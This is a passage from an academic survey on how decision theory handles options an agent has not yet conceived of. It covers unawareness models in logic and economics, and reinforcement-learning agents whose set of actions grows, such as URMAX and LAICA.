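The walker's decision matrix can illustrate how to specify an option that does not yet exist. She starts with her original two rows, the umbrella (6 in rain, 5 in dry weather) and going without (0 and 10). She adds a third row and writes *x* for its unknown utility in rain and *y* for its unknown utility in dry weather. With a 0.4 chance of rain, the new act will be the best of the three if

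0.4*x* + 0.6*y* > 6.0.

She can now look for specific kinds of improvement. If the new option protects her from rain as well as the umbrella does (*x* = 6), its dry-day value only needs to be slightly above 6. That might lead her to look for an umbrella that folds into a pocket. If it leaves her hands as free in dry weather as carrying nothing does (*y* = 10), any value above 0 in rain is enough, so even a waterproof cap might do. The kind of option Deutsch had in mind, which involves no trade-off, needs *x* to be at least 6 and *y* at least 10.

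Like Weitzman's research department, she can write all this down before anyone has designed the thing.

To get from the numbers to a garment, she needs something like C-K theory, a design theory that Hatchuel and Benoît Weil had developed and named after its two parts, concepts and knowledge. A concept here is a description that her present knowledge neither confirms nor rules out, such as "something that keeps off rain and leaves both hands free". She adds a property, perhaps that she wears it, and asks what she knows about things people wear. She may remember waterproof cloth, or go and find out about it. She keeps adding properties and knowledge until she has something she knows how to make, or learns that the concept is impossible.

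The inequality does not help with most of this work. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy it, and it does not show which pairs belong to possible garments, how likely she is to find one, or the cost of trying. The table may also have the wrong columns. If a jacket turned out to be unbearably hot on a warm wet day, she would have to split the rain column by temperature before she could assign the jacket a utility there. C-K theory describes how a designer moves between what she wants and what she knows, but she still has to supply the next property herself.

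Le Glatin and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in a 15-year project at Zodiac Aerospace, an equipment maker that employed one of them. The firm wanted to enter the market for aircraft ice detectors, which a single supplier controlled. They used 20 interviews and the project's files to reconstruct the probabilities and utilities behind the early decision, and found that the firm should have gone into systems for removing ice. But when another company offered its patented detector, the project manager consulted an engineer who said he could devise one that avoided the patent, and the firm pursued detection instead.

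Le Glatin and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call this a reversal of preferences that only a "generative rationality" can explain. Like the waiter who mentioned the frog's legs, the engineer provided new information along with a new option, in this case about what the firm could do. In the reconstruction of the later decision, detection looked more likely to succeed than removal and had the higher expected utility. Expected utility theory does not explain why the manager went to ask the engineer, and Le Glatin and colleagues concede that they do not fully understand where such actions come from.

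### A short list and a bad ranking

A student who recommends the car park because she never thought of the trolley has broken no rule of expected utility theory. To test whether she also ranks options badly, an experimenter would have to show her both. If she then picked the trolley, her only fault was not having thought of it. The Oklahoma experiments are therefore evidence about how people decide, but they do not count against the theory as a standard for ranking the options someone has.

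The two faults are harder to tell apart for an observer who sees only what people choose. Smaldino and Richerson ask why diners do not punch the waiter. Most have no reason to, and the idea never occurs to them. A man whose girlfriend has left him for the waiter does consider it, but may decide that it would get him into too much trouble. He then behaves like the other diners, but if he learned that he could get away with it, he might punch the waiter, while they still would not.

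## Whether an unconceived option is already in the model, 1988 to 2025

A diner who never thinks of punching the waiter could still do it. His arm works and the waiter is within reach, so in one sense the punch was among his options all along. A defender of the standard theory can say the same about every invention. On this view, inventors never add options but only discover ones they already had.

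### Ten movements and twenty steps

Suppose an agent has 10 basic movements, such as closing a hand or lifting a foot, and makes one of them at each of 20 steps. She has 10²⁰ possible sequences, which include every 20-step plan she will ever invent from those movements. Sewing a hood onto a jacket takes more than 20 steps, but a larger set that allows enough steps contains the right sequence of movements even before anybody has thought of a hood.

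If this is correct, the theory needs no rule for adding options, because invention is a kind of learning. Before the walker thought of the jacket, she was unsure what each sequence of movements would lead to. Her idea tells her what one of them leads to, and its expected utility rises. Savage already asked her to rank acts that she could not perform, so it seems a modest further demand that she rank all the acts she can. An observer could also use one list of options for Monday and Tuesday. (Some models of machine learning treat new actions this way, as draws from a fixed set of potential ones.)

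The first problem is the size of the set. An agent who assessed a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years to assess 10²⁰ of them. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, made a similar calculation for "universal plans", which prescribe what an agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence. An agent that took account of only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. By the estimate Pollock cites, that is about a trillion times the number of elementary particles in the universe.

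A defender can answer that the theory describes an ideal agent, and that real agents fall short of it. Pollock replied that a theory of rational choice should guide real agents' decisions, so it cannot require what they cannot do. His reply is convincing if the walker wants advice, but less so if an observer only wants to represent her choices, since he can leave most of the ranking unspecified.

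Shorter plans would be easier to survey, but Pollock argued that there is usually no best one, because you can nearly always beat a plan by adding an errand to one of its rivals. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first is better. Delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery may be better still, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that.

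Pollock concluded that an agent should act on the best plans it has found so far. Its adopted plans together make up a master plan, *M*, which it should change whenever doing so raises the expected utility of the whole. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver by truck. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 and the silver 8, each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once does an expected 6 units of damage to the truck. One trip with both is worth 11, more than moving the gold alone (9) or the silver alone (7), so the agent adopts it. Then it thinks of making two trips. Two trips are worth 16, so it replaces the old plan with the new ones. Simon's agent would have kept the single trip if 11 was good enough.

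This is a sensible way to treat a new option once the agent has thought of it, but in the example the two trips simply occur to the agent. Pollock pointed out that there are infinitely many possible changes, so an agent could not find good ones by trying changes at random. He gave only a preliminary account of how it should search for them.

### Invention as calculation

The second problem with the fixed set concerns what an inventor learns. Suppose the walker knows how cloth folds, how thread holds and how water runs off a slope. Those facts may imply what a given sequence of stitches would produce. By the rules of probability, anything that follows from what she is certain of has a probability of 1. A walker who obeyed those rules perfectly would therefore have known about the hood as soon as she knew about cloth and thread. Only people who had failed to work out the consequences of their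 beliefs could then invent anything.

The view that an unconceived option is already in the model is partly true, because a mathematician who finds a proof learns something that followed from the axioms all along. But on this view, the standard theory describes the agent after she has finished inventing. *Unawareness of Theorems* models agents who miss a theorem but are otherwise rational. It gives them several state spaces instead of a single fixed list of states, because the easier method of letting them have false beliefs would also allow every other kind of mistake.

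Third, the set may not be fixed. An eleventh movement gives the agent 11²⁰, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, sequences, more than five in six of which are new. A robot gains movements when an engineer fits it with a new gripper. The defender could include the gripper's movements from the start, as signals that do nothing until the gripper is fitted, but he would have to know about every device that anyone might ever attach.

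The reply is more convincing when applied to people. Someone who buys a sewing machine works it with the same hands and feet, so the movements available to her stay the same and only their results change. But she needs to know about sewing machines before she can assess those results.

### Probability zero

Another way to keep everything in the model is to give the unconceived possibility probability zero. On Monday the walker's states would include some in which a neighbour wears a hood, but these would not affect any expected utility, so she would choose as if she had never thought of them.

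However, she could not learn about hoods later. Conditioning on new evidence *F* gives an event *E* the probability *P*(*E* and *F*) / *P*(*F*). If *P*(*E*) is zero, *P*(*E* and *F*) is zero too, so no evidence she thought possible can raise the probability of *E*. If she saw a neighbour in a hood, *P*(*F*) would also be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

Giving an event probability zero also expresses a strong opinion. If the walker gives "a neighbour wears a hood" a probability of zero, she gives "no neighbour wears a hood" a probability of 1, so she should be willing to pay almost £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if no hood appears. A walker who has never thought of hoods has no opinion about either event. We cannot represent this by giving both events probability zero, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

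An observer will find it hard to tell the two walkers apart, since offering the ticket makes her think of hoods. Her answer may still help him. If the ticket pays £100 when a hood appears, a walker who was certain that none would appear will pay nothing for it, while one who had never thought of hoods before the offer might pay a few pounds.

The proposal works even less well for acts. Savage's theory assigns no probabilities to acts, so wearing the jacket cannot be an act with probability zero. In Jeffrey's theory it can, but its desirability depends on probabilities conditional on her wearing the jacket, which are undefined when that act has probability zero, so the model would include the act without giving it a value.

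In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a logic that separates unawareness from disbelief. In each state, the agent has a list of the sentences she is aware of. She implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and explicitly believes it if it is also on her list. "Either a neighbour wears a hood or none does" is true in every state, so the walker implicitly believes it, but she does not explicitly believe it because no sentence on her list mentions hoods. The logic puts few limits on the list, but the modeller can add more, such as requiring that someone who is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts.

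### The theorem of 1998

Economists usually work with events rather than sentences. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. Knowledge is then a rule that assigns each event *E* an event *K*(*E*), the set of states in which the agent knows *E*. We can try to add unawareness in the same way, with *U*(*E*) as the set of states in which she is unaware of *E*. In what follows, Ω is the set of all states, which is the trivially true event; ∅ is the empty set; and ¬ means "not".

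Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that this cannot work. Their proof needs only four assumptions, each of which looks harmless:

- If she is unaware of *E*, she does not know *E*, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of *E*. (To know that she was unaware of hoods, she would have to have hoods in mind.)
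- If she is unaware of *E*, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.
- She always knows the trivially true event.

The proof takes four lines.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) | If she is unaware of *E*, she is unaware of that unawareness. |
| *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) | If she is unaware of an event, she does not know that she does not know it. Here the event is *U*(*E*). |
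| ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) = Ω | She never knows that she is unaware of *E*, so "she does not know it" is true in every state. |
| ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅ | She always knows the trivially true event, so there is no state in which she fails to know it. |

Substituting Ω into the second line turns its right-hand side into ¬*K*(Ω), which is empty. *U*(*E*) is a subset of ¬*K*(Ω), so it is empty too. Since *E* could be any event, there is no state in which she is unaware of any event.

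The proof depends on treating events as sets. "The walker does not know that she is unaware of hoods" and "it is raining or it is not" are both true in every state. In a model made only of sets, they are therefore the same event, so if she knows the one about rain, she also knows the one about hoods. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, they are two different sentences, and only the one about rain needs to be on her list.

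*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke 2023) rejects the assumption that an unaware agent knows the trivially true event, Ω, and replaces it with a weaker one. This blocks the proof, but the other three assumptions still imply that an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω. Every event implies Ω, so if she also knows whatever follows from what she knows, she cannot know anything. For example, someone who had never thought of hoods would not know that it was raining. We can avoid this only if we allow her to know an event without knowing everything that follows from it.

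*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) goes further and denies that the theorem rules out standard state spaces. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces fail to model at most one of them. How much the theorem proves therefore depends partly on what we mean by "unaware".

### State spaces of different richness

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, found a way to keep both sets and unawareness. In their model, which they published in its final form in 2006, there are several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. The spaces form a kind of ladder, with richer vocabularies higher up. (The ladder can have branches, because one person may be aware of hoods but not capes, and another of capes but not hoods.)

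The walker's case needs only two state spaces. The lower space has two states, rain and dry. The upper space has four: rain with hoods in town, rain without hoods, dry with hoods and dry without hoods. Removing the information about hoods from an upper state gives the corresponding lower state. On a rainy day in a town with hoods, the true state is in the upper space, but the walker reasons in the lower space and considers only rain and dry.

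The event "it is raining" contains the lower state rain and both upper states with rain, so the walker can know it. The event "there are hoods in town" contains two upper states, and "there are no hoods in town" contains the other two. The lower states belong to neither, so "there are hoods in town or there are not" is true in the four upper states but not in the two lower ones. The walker does not know it, although she does know that it is raining or dry.

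The proof now fails at its third line. "She does not know that she is unaware of hoods" is true only in states whose vocabulary includes hoods, so the event it describes is no longer Ω, and she can know Ω without knowing that event. All four assumptions can therefore hold for an agent who is unaware of something.

This model describes the walker well for an observer who knows about hoods. He can place her in the lower space on Monday and in the upper one on Tuesday, and add the jacket to her acts when she moves up. But he had to build the upper space himself, and if she later invents something he hasn't thought of either, the model won't contain it. The highest space is again a fixed set of everything that anybody in the model can come to think of, though nobody in the model has to survey it. The walker can't use the model on Monday, because she is then aware of only the lower space.

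### What counts as an option

Philosophers have approached the problem by asking what an option is. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes an agent who believes that her options are *A* and *B*, when in fact they are *A* and *C*. Both *B* and *C* have a higher expected utility than *A*. The theory should prescribe neither *B*, which she cannot do, nor *C*, which she does not realise she can do. So we cannot identify her options simply with what she can do, or with what she thinks she can do.

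Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002) begins with acts that may fail. Suppose you can go to a film (value 10) or read a book at home (value 6). The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. The expected utility of going to the film is still 10, because it is an average over only the cases in which you go, so the chance of a strike does not lower it.

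The usual remedy is to say that you choose between trying to go and staying at home. Pollock objected that people cannot always try. If you watch someone burn a wooden block to ashes, you cannot then try to paint it red. Trying to do something complicated means trying to carry out a plan for it, so a person without a plan when the time comes cannot try.

He therefore proposed a different measure for an act *A*:

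*P*(can try *A*) × [*EV*(try *A*) − *EV*(do nothing, given that one can try *A*)],

where *EV* is expected utility in the usual sense, and "do nothing" means trying none of the alternatives. The measure is zero if there is no chance of being able to try. It equals the gain from the policy "try *A* if you can", compared with doing nothing.

On Monday morning the walker has no plan for a hooded jacket, so she cannot try to wear one, and her choice is not at fault for leaving it out. Pollock's measure also applies to an act she can describe only by its purpose. Suppose she resolves to go out on Friday in something that keeps her head dry and leaves her hands free. She gives herself a one in four chance of having thought of such a thing by then, and expects a walk in it to be worth 6.8, compared with 6.0 if she goes out without an umbrella. The measure is 0.25 × (6.8 − 6.0) = 0.2, the same figure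 she got from her record of 40 wet weeks. Pollock allows such a resolution, since on his account one can decide to fly to Los Angeles before choosing a flight.

Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that an agent's options are the decisions she can make. The view is attractive because decisions seem to be under her control even when their results are not. Schwarz reports that Hedden illustrated the idea with a simple test, on which someone can decide to do a thing as long as she does not believe that she would fail to do it if she decided to. Taken literally, the test wrongly implies that the walker can decide to wear a hooded jacket. She has no beliefs about hooded jackets, so she does not believe that she would fail to wear one if she decided to. Hedden's view needs the further condition that she can form the decision, which excludes acts she has not thought of from her options.

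Pollock had already objected to treating decisions as options. In his example, deciding to run for Congress might upset your wife, but running might please her because she would be excited about it by then. He did not think her reaction to the decision should count against running.

Schwarz himself objects that an experienced marksman has control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle, but could not describe thousands of different decisions to himself. Suppose someone offered him a prize for setting his joints in one exact configuration, specified by a list of forces. He can make that movement, but failing to win the prize would not make him irrational, because he does not know which of his movements fits the list. The fixed set of 10²⁰ sequences has the same problem, because it may include a sequence that the agent can perform but cannot choose for what it would achieve.

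Schwarz's solution is to represent each decision by a label with no descriptive content. He starts with a robot whose motor commands usually, but not always, produce the intended movement. He gives each command a label, such as *X*, and the robot assigns probabilities to what will happen if it chooses *X*. It might assign 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying in place, because the floor may be slippery. It can revise these probabilities by choosing *X* and seeing what happens. Schwarz thinks human decisions work in a similar way. He calls the labels "virtual" option propositions because they do not describe any way the world might be.

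On this account, the walker has a label for making the first stitch before she has thought of a hood. She does not know what a long series of such choices would produce, so inventing the jacket means learning about options she already has. This is a better version of the fixed-set reply because she chooses one step at a time and need not rank whole sequences.

But human decisions include more than movements. Schwarz gives the example of going to Paris in the summer, and it is unclear whether the walker has a label for "make a hooded jacket". He requires an option for anything that an available decision would bring about, and he counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. If being told about hoods is such a variation, the decision is available on Monday and needs a label; otherwise, she gains the label on Tuesday and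 her set of options has grown. Schwarz acknowledges that he has not specified which variations count, such as whether someone with a severe fear of spiders could want to touch one.

### Acts written as programs

All these accounts leave the walker's states in place and explain how acts fit in. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) begins instead with her language, which contains basic choices, such as "take the umbrella" and "go without", and tests, which are yes-or-no questions such as "is it cloudy?". An act is a short program of the form "if it is cloudy, take the umbrella, else go without". Programs can contain other programs, so she can form longer plans. With one test and two basic choices, there are four plans that differ in what she would do.

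She ranks the programs, and no states or consequences come into it. The main condition on her ranking is called cancellation. Take these two pairs of plans:

| | If cloudy | If clear |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, plan 1 | Umbrella | Umbrella |
| First pair, plan 2 | None | None |
| Second pair, plan 1 | Umbrella | None |
| Second pair, plan 2 | None | Umbrella |

Under either sky, one plan in each pair gives her an umbrella and the other gives "none". If she thinks plan 1 of the first pair is at least as good as plan 1 of the second, cancellation requires her to think plan 2 of the second pair is at least as good as plan 2 of the first. Both comparisons depend only on whether she prefers to have an umbrella under a clear sky, so it would be odd to judge them differently. The general condition extends this reasoning to lists of plans of any length.

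Blume and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies this condition exactly when we can find states, consequences, probabilities and utilities that represent her as maximising expected utility. If she cannot compare some of the programs, the representation may need several probability or utility functions. We work out the states from her preferences and her language, whereas Savage started from a list of them. If she can compare all the programs, one state for each combination of answers to the tests is enough, so with *n* tests we need at most 2ⁿ states.

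The states may include things that the agent cannot talk about. In one of their examples, an investor with no tests prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and prefers the shares to nothing. If the only consequences are $50,000 and nothing, we need two states to represent her preferences. In one the shares turn out as good as $50,000, and in the other they are worthless. She behaves as if she were unsure which state she is in, but her language has no words for "Google is a good investment". Kreps's subjective tastes had a similar status.

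This approach also reduces the drawbacks of treating invention as calculation. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, 18 per cent of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients would survive, and 44 per cent did when they read the same results as deaths. Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests, which the agent need not see as equivalent unless their equivalence is part of her own theory of the world. They also allow for an agent who misses purely logical equivalences. Such an agent can maximise expected utility and still fail to see what follows from her knowledge of cloth and thread.

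When the walker thinks of the jacket, her language gains a third basic choice, and the number of plans rises from four to nine. If she also starts to ask whether it is hot, because a jacket can be too warm, the number rises to 81. Cancellation restricts how she may rank the new plans, but it does not require her to keep her ranking of the old ones. Blume and colleagues show that conditioning can represent both learning the answer to a test and settling a comparison she had been unable to make. Becoming aware of a new test is a different kind of learning, which they left for later work.

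*Language-based Decisions* (2021) takes a related approach and describes acts by their effects, as in "if it rains, bring it about that my head is dry and my hands are free". The agent must also decide which particular situation she takes such a loose description to mean. A walker can therefore rank having a dry head and free hands before she has thought of a hood, but she still has to work out how to bring this about and whether she can. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach from single acts to sequences of acts.

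### Two people with different words

In constructive decision theory, each agent has her own language, so two people can trade Google shares even if one thinks in price-earnings ratios and the other in astrological signs. They do not need a common list of states to trade, but they need some common ground to discuss their reasons. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin 2026, first circulated in 2025) works out how much of one person's language another can understand.

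In their example, one speaker describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan (taken as $15). When the second speaker says that the price is between 500 and 700 yuan ($75 to $105), the first can't express that range exactly, but she can translate it in two ways. The inner translation, $80 to $100, is the widest range she can express that guarantees his statement. The outer translation, $70 to $110, is the narrowest that his statement guarantees. If she has probabilities for her own ranges, the probability of his statement is at least that of the inner translation and at most that of the outer one.

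Sometimes there is no outer translation. Suppose the second speaker allows for negative oil prices, which occurred briefly during the Covid pandemic, and the first speaker regards them as impossible. "Below 200 yuan" then includes cases that none of the first speaker's statements covers.

The walker would have the same two problems with her friend from the town where everyone wears hoods. If he says that he went out in a hooded jacket, her outer translation is that he went out without an umbrella. Her inner translation is empty, because nothing she can say guarantees a jacket. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he went out without an umbrella, she can only place the probability of his statement between 0 and 0.7. If she also assumes that anyone without an umbrella gets wet in the rain, and he says that he walked through the rain without one and stayed dry, his statement has no outer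 translation.

Guerdjikova and colleagues proved that a single state space can accommodate both languages if and only if there are translations between them that satisfy three conditions. The main condition is that a translation should add no more vagueness than necessary. They suggest that the two speakers could also be one person before and after her awareness changes. On Tuesday, the walker could use this method to build a state space that covers both her old language and her new one, and see which of Monday's descriptions were too coarse. She could not have built it on Monday, when she had only the old language.

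## Learning agents whose set of actions grows, 2010 to 2026

The walker decides again every morning, so she has many chances to find an option she is missing. Machine learning researchers study agents that also choose repeatedly, sometimes thousands of times, and gradually learn which actions bring reward. In most of this work, the programmer gives the agent a complete list of actions at the start, but a few models let the list grow.

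The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Unlike in Savage's theory, the agent moves between states, and her actions affect where she goes next. A robot might move between a kitchen, a corridor and an office, and its next state depends only on where it is and what it does, not on how it got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find one that earns a high reward over the long run. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards and has to learn them by acting.

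### An action called "explore"

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, gave their agent an incomplete list of actions and one extra action, "explore". Exploring leaves her in the same state, but it may make her aware of a new action, which she can then try. The model has separate rewards for exploring with and without success, because a chess player who thinks for ten minutes without finding a new move has lost that time, while one who finds a move may get a thrill from it. The agent explores only if she suspects that some actions are missing. Otherwise she carries on with the ones she knows.

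The difficulty of finding a new action depends on *D*(*j*, *t*), the probability that the *t*-th attempt succeeds, given that *j* actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to search after every miss, so *D* rises with *t*. If she instead tests points at random in a fixed space, *D* stays constant.

Halpern and colleagues expected *D* to fall for someone looking for a proof, because she would come to doubt that a proof exists. That reason is not quite right, since *D* is already conditional on *j* actions remaining. But *D* could still fall, because the longer she fails, the more likely it is that the proof is hard.

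### A search that may never succeed

Their simplest example has one state and one missing action. Suppose the best act the walker knows is worth 6.0 every morning. She knows that exactly one other act exists and that it is worth 6.8, but she doesn't know what it is. A mathematician may similarly know how valuable a proof would be without having one. Let *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², so her first attempt has a 1/4 chance of finding the act, her second 1/9 and her third 1/16.

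The chance that an attempt fails is

1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² = *t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1).

The chance that the first three all fail is therefore

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) = 1/2 × 5/4 = 5/8,

because everything between the first fraction and the last cancels. After *t* attempts the chance that she has still found nothing is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). It is about 0.545 after ten attempts and 0.5005 after a thousand, and it never falls to one half. However long she searches, she is more likely than not to go without the jacket, and her expected long-run reward cannot exceed 6.4, halfway between the two acts.

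The general result depends on what happens when we add up *D*(1, *t*) over all attempts. Suppose that the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed. Suppose also that at least one action is missing, and that the highest possible reward is more than the known actions can earn. Halpern and colleagues proved that there is then some shortfall that no algorithm can avoid in every decision problem compatible with what the agent knows. This holds even if she knows all the states, the number of actions, the highest reward and everything about the actions already on her list. (If there is only one state, the sum must be of *D*(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of actions actually missing.)

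If the sum of *D*(1, *t*) is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to play near-optimally. This means that, with a probability as high as we like, the agent's average reward comes as close as we like to the best she could earn with all the actions.

URMAX extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. An agent using RMAX assumes that any action she has not tried often enough gives the highest possible reward. This makes her try it, and once she has enough results, she replaces the assumption with what she has observed. URMAX treats newly discovered actions the same way and limits how often she explores in each state. When she reaches the limit, the algorithm changes the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so she never explores there again.

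The limit is the smallest number of attempts *M* for which

*D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … + *D*(1, *M*) ≥ ln(4*N*/*δ*),

where *N* is the number of states and *δ* is the error allowance, the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. Since 1 − *x* is never more than *e*⁻ˣ, the chance that all *M* attempts miss an action that exists is at most *δ*/4*N*. The rest of the allowance covers mistakes about what the actions do. With one state and an error allowance of 0.05, the sum must reach ln 80, or about 4.38. If every attempt has a chance of 0.01, that takes 439 attempts.

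| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Attempts if the allowance is 0.05 | Attempts if it is 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 439 | 899 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 121 | about 12,200 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The sum in the bottom row never exceeds 0.65. Yet an agent in that position has a 0.25 chance of finding the action on her first attempt, compared with 0.01 for an agent whose chance is constant. The agent with the constant chance is more likely to have found the action only from the 68th attempt onwards.

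The speed of URMAX depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as in the middle row, the time needed is polynomial in 1/*δ* and the size of the problem, which computer scientists usually consider feasible. If it grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm, the time may be exponential. Halpern and colleagues concluded that engineers should design a robot's actions by hand if the robot would take too long to discover them.

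All these results concern the average reward over an unlimited future, so 439 mornings spent thinking do not change the average. Exploring takes up a turn in this model, so a walker with only 439 mornings left would spend them all thinking about clothes and never go for a walk.

### Where the discovery probability comes from

The agent does not need to know how many states or actions there are, because URMAX can start with low guesses and raise them. But someone has to supply *D*, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective probability. They deliberately leave the space of potential actions undescribed. In a video game, that space might include every combination of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam, while a beginner thinks only of the arrow keys.

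The easiest case is a finite space that somebody understands. When a program learns to fly a helicopter by testing control settings at random, *D* is a constant that the program's designers can estimate. They can estimate it only because they have already listed the settings, as in the reply that every invention belongs to a fixed universal set. They cannot make this calculation when an agent hopes for something that nobody has listed.

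She can form an estimate for the early attempts from experience, such as the walker's record of 10 improvements in 40 wet weeks. However, whether the sum is finite depends on attempts she has not made yet. Suppose that under one hypothesis *D* stays at 0.01 for ever, while under another it is 0.01 for the first thousand attempts and then falls off as 1/*t*². After a thousand failures she has the same evidence for both. If she keeps going, she will almost certainly succeed under the first hypothesis but may never succeed under the second.

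The result also relies on the assumption that an action is at least as easy to find when more are missing. Halpern and colleagues show what can happen without it. Suppose *D*(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*), so the chance that *t* attempts all fail is *j*/(*t* + *j*). If the agent knows that at most 10 actions are missing, 190 failures are enough, because they would have a probability of at most 0.05 if any were left to find. If she has no upper limit, 1,710 actions might be missing, and then 190 failures would have a probability of 0.9. In their example the best action is also worth more when there are more actions, so she could be earning a small fraction of what is possible without any sign of it.

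### Learning from an expert

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, replaced unexplained discovery with advice from an expert. Their learner describes each state by a set of variables, such as whether it is raining, and may start out unaware of some variables and some actions. The expert interrupts only if the learner is losing more than a set tolerance or taking too long to finish, and then names an action that would have been better than the one the learner just took. If that action is new to the learner, the learner adds it to its set of available actions.

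The advice can also reveal a missing variable. Suppose the expert says on Monday that the umbrella would have been better than the sun hat, and on Thursday says the opposite. To a learner who has no concept of rain, the two days look the same, so the advice seems to conflict. She asks what was different, and the expert answers "rain". She asks a similar question if states that look the same to her give different rewards.

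When the learner hears of a new variable, she throws away her old counts but keeps the relative probabilities they led to. Suppose she gave 0.7 to the hypothesis that getting wet depends on rain and 0.3 to the hypothesis that it does not. When she learns that umbrellas exist, she sets aside a tenth of each probability for a version of that hypothesis in which umbrellas also matter. The old hypotheses now have 0.63 and 0.27, and the new versions have 0.07 and 0.03. Innes and Lascarides compare this to reverse Bayesianism, a rule from economics for keeping old probabilities in proportion. She makes no such adjustment for a newly discovered action, because she has no past results for it and starts a new model of its effects.

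Innes and Lascarides proved that the learner's average loss eventually settles at or below the expert's tolerance, provided that every variable matters to the best policy and that following this policy always finishes the task. They tested the method on a robot that fetches coffee and on a factory with 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. In both, the learner reached optimal or near-optimal behavior, and it learned faster than one that started over after every discovery. The coffee robot started with one action, moving. When its expert was very tolerant, the expert typically never told it that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry improved its reward only a little.

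The expert in this model knows the whole problem, is always willing to help and never makes a mistake. The model therefore fits an apprentice, or the walker with the forgotten jacket, but not the first person to think of a hood.

### Actions that arrive from outside

The managers of an online shop keep adding products, and its recommendation program has to learn when to recommend each one. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) models an agent whose new actions arrive in batches through a process it does not control. The agent would lose what it had learned if it started from scratch after each batch, but it could not benefit from the new actions if it ignored them.

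They assumed that every possible action has a position in a hidden space, and that actions with nearby positions have similar effects. If the actions are tutorial videos, for example, a video's position reflects its topic, length and difficulty. The agent sees only a label for each video and must infer the video's position from the effects of using it.

On this assumption, the best policy using the available actions falls short of the best policy using all possible actions by at most

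*γρεR*/(1 − *γ*)².

Here *γ* is the agent's discount factor for a reward one step later, *ρ* limits how quickly effects change with position, and *R* is the largest reward. The spacing *ε* is the greatest distance from any available action to its nearest available neighbour. A small *ε* is reassuring only if the available actions are spread across the whole space, because two nearly identical jackets are close together even if many other garments are missing. In a corollary, Chandak and colleagues make the necessary assumption that new actions can come from anywhere in the space, and conclude that the shortfall then disappears as batches keep arriving.

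The LAICA algorithm splits the policy in two. One part picks a position in the space, which amounts to picking a kind of effect. The other part finds an available action near that position. When a new batch of actions arrives, the agent first updates only the second part, which requires observing how actions change the state but not what reward they bring. The agent then improves the first part to use the new actions.

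Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 moves and on simulated users choosing among 1,498 video tutorials or 1,843 software tools. The better of its two versions did almost twice as well as either learning from scratch or adding the new actions to an ordinary policy. But the tests suited the method, because the experimenters split each complete set of actions at random into five batches, so every new batch resembled the earlier ones. Chandak and colleagues do not expect LAICA to work well when new actions are unrelated to the old ones. For example, such a learner could use its experience with other jackets to estimate how a hooded jacket will perform in rain, but that experience would have helped it much less with the first umbrella.

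### Discovering what another player can do

Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory leaves no room for surprise, because it assumes the players know everything that can happen. Schipper quotes this complaint in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) and tries to answer it. He distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived of.

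In his first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She thinks the employee could do it in two ways, and she prefers either one to doing the job herself. But he has a third way, which is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. She delegates, he takes the third way, and next time she does the job herself.

Game theorists often interpret an equilibrium as a pattern that people settle into after playing a game many times. The manager and the employee both chose rationally in the first round, but those choices could not become a settled pattern because the round changed her picture of the game. Schipper calls a game "self-confirming" when playing it leads to no more discoveries. He proved that players in any finite game with unawareness can reach a self-confirming game by playing rationally, and that this game has an equilibrium. The discoveries must eventually stop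 because players never forget one and there are only finitely many to make.

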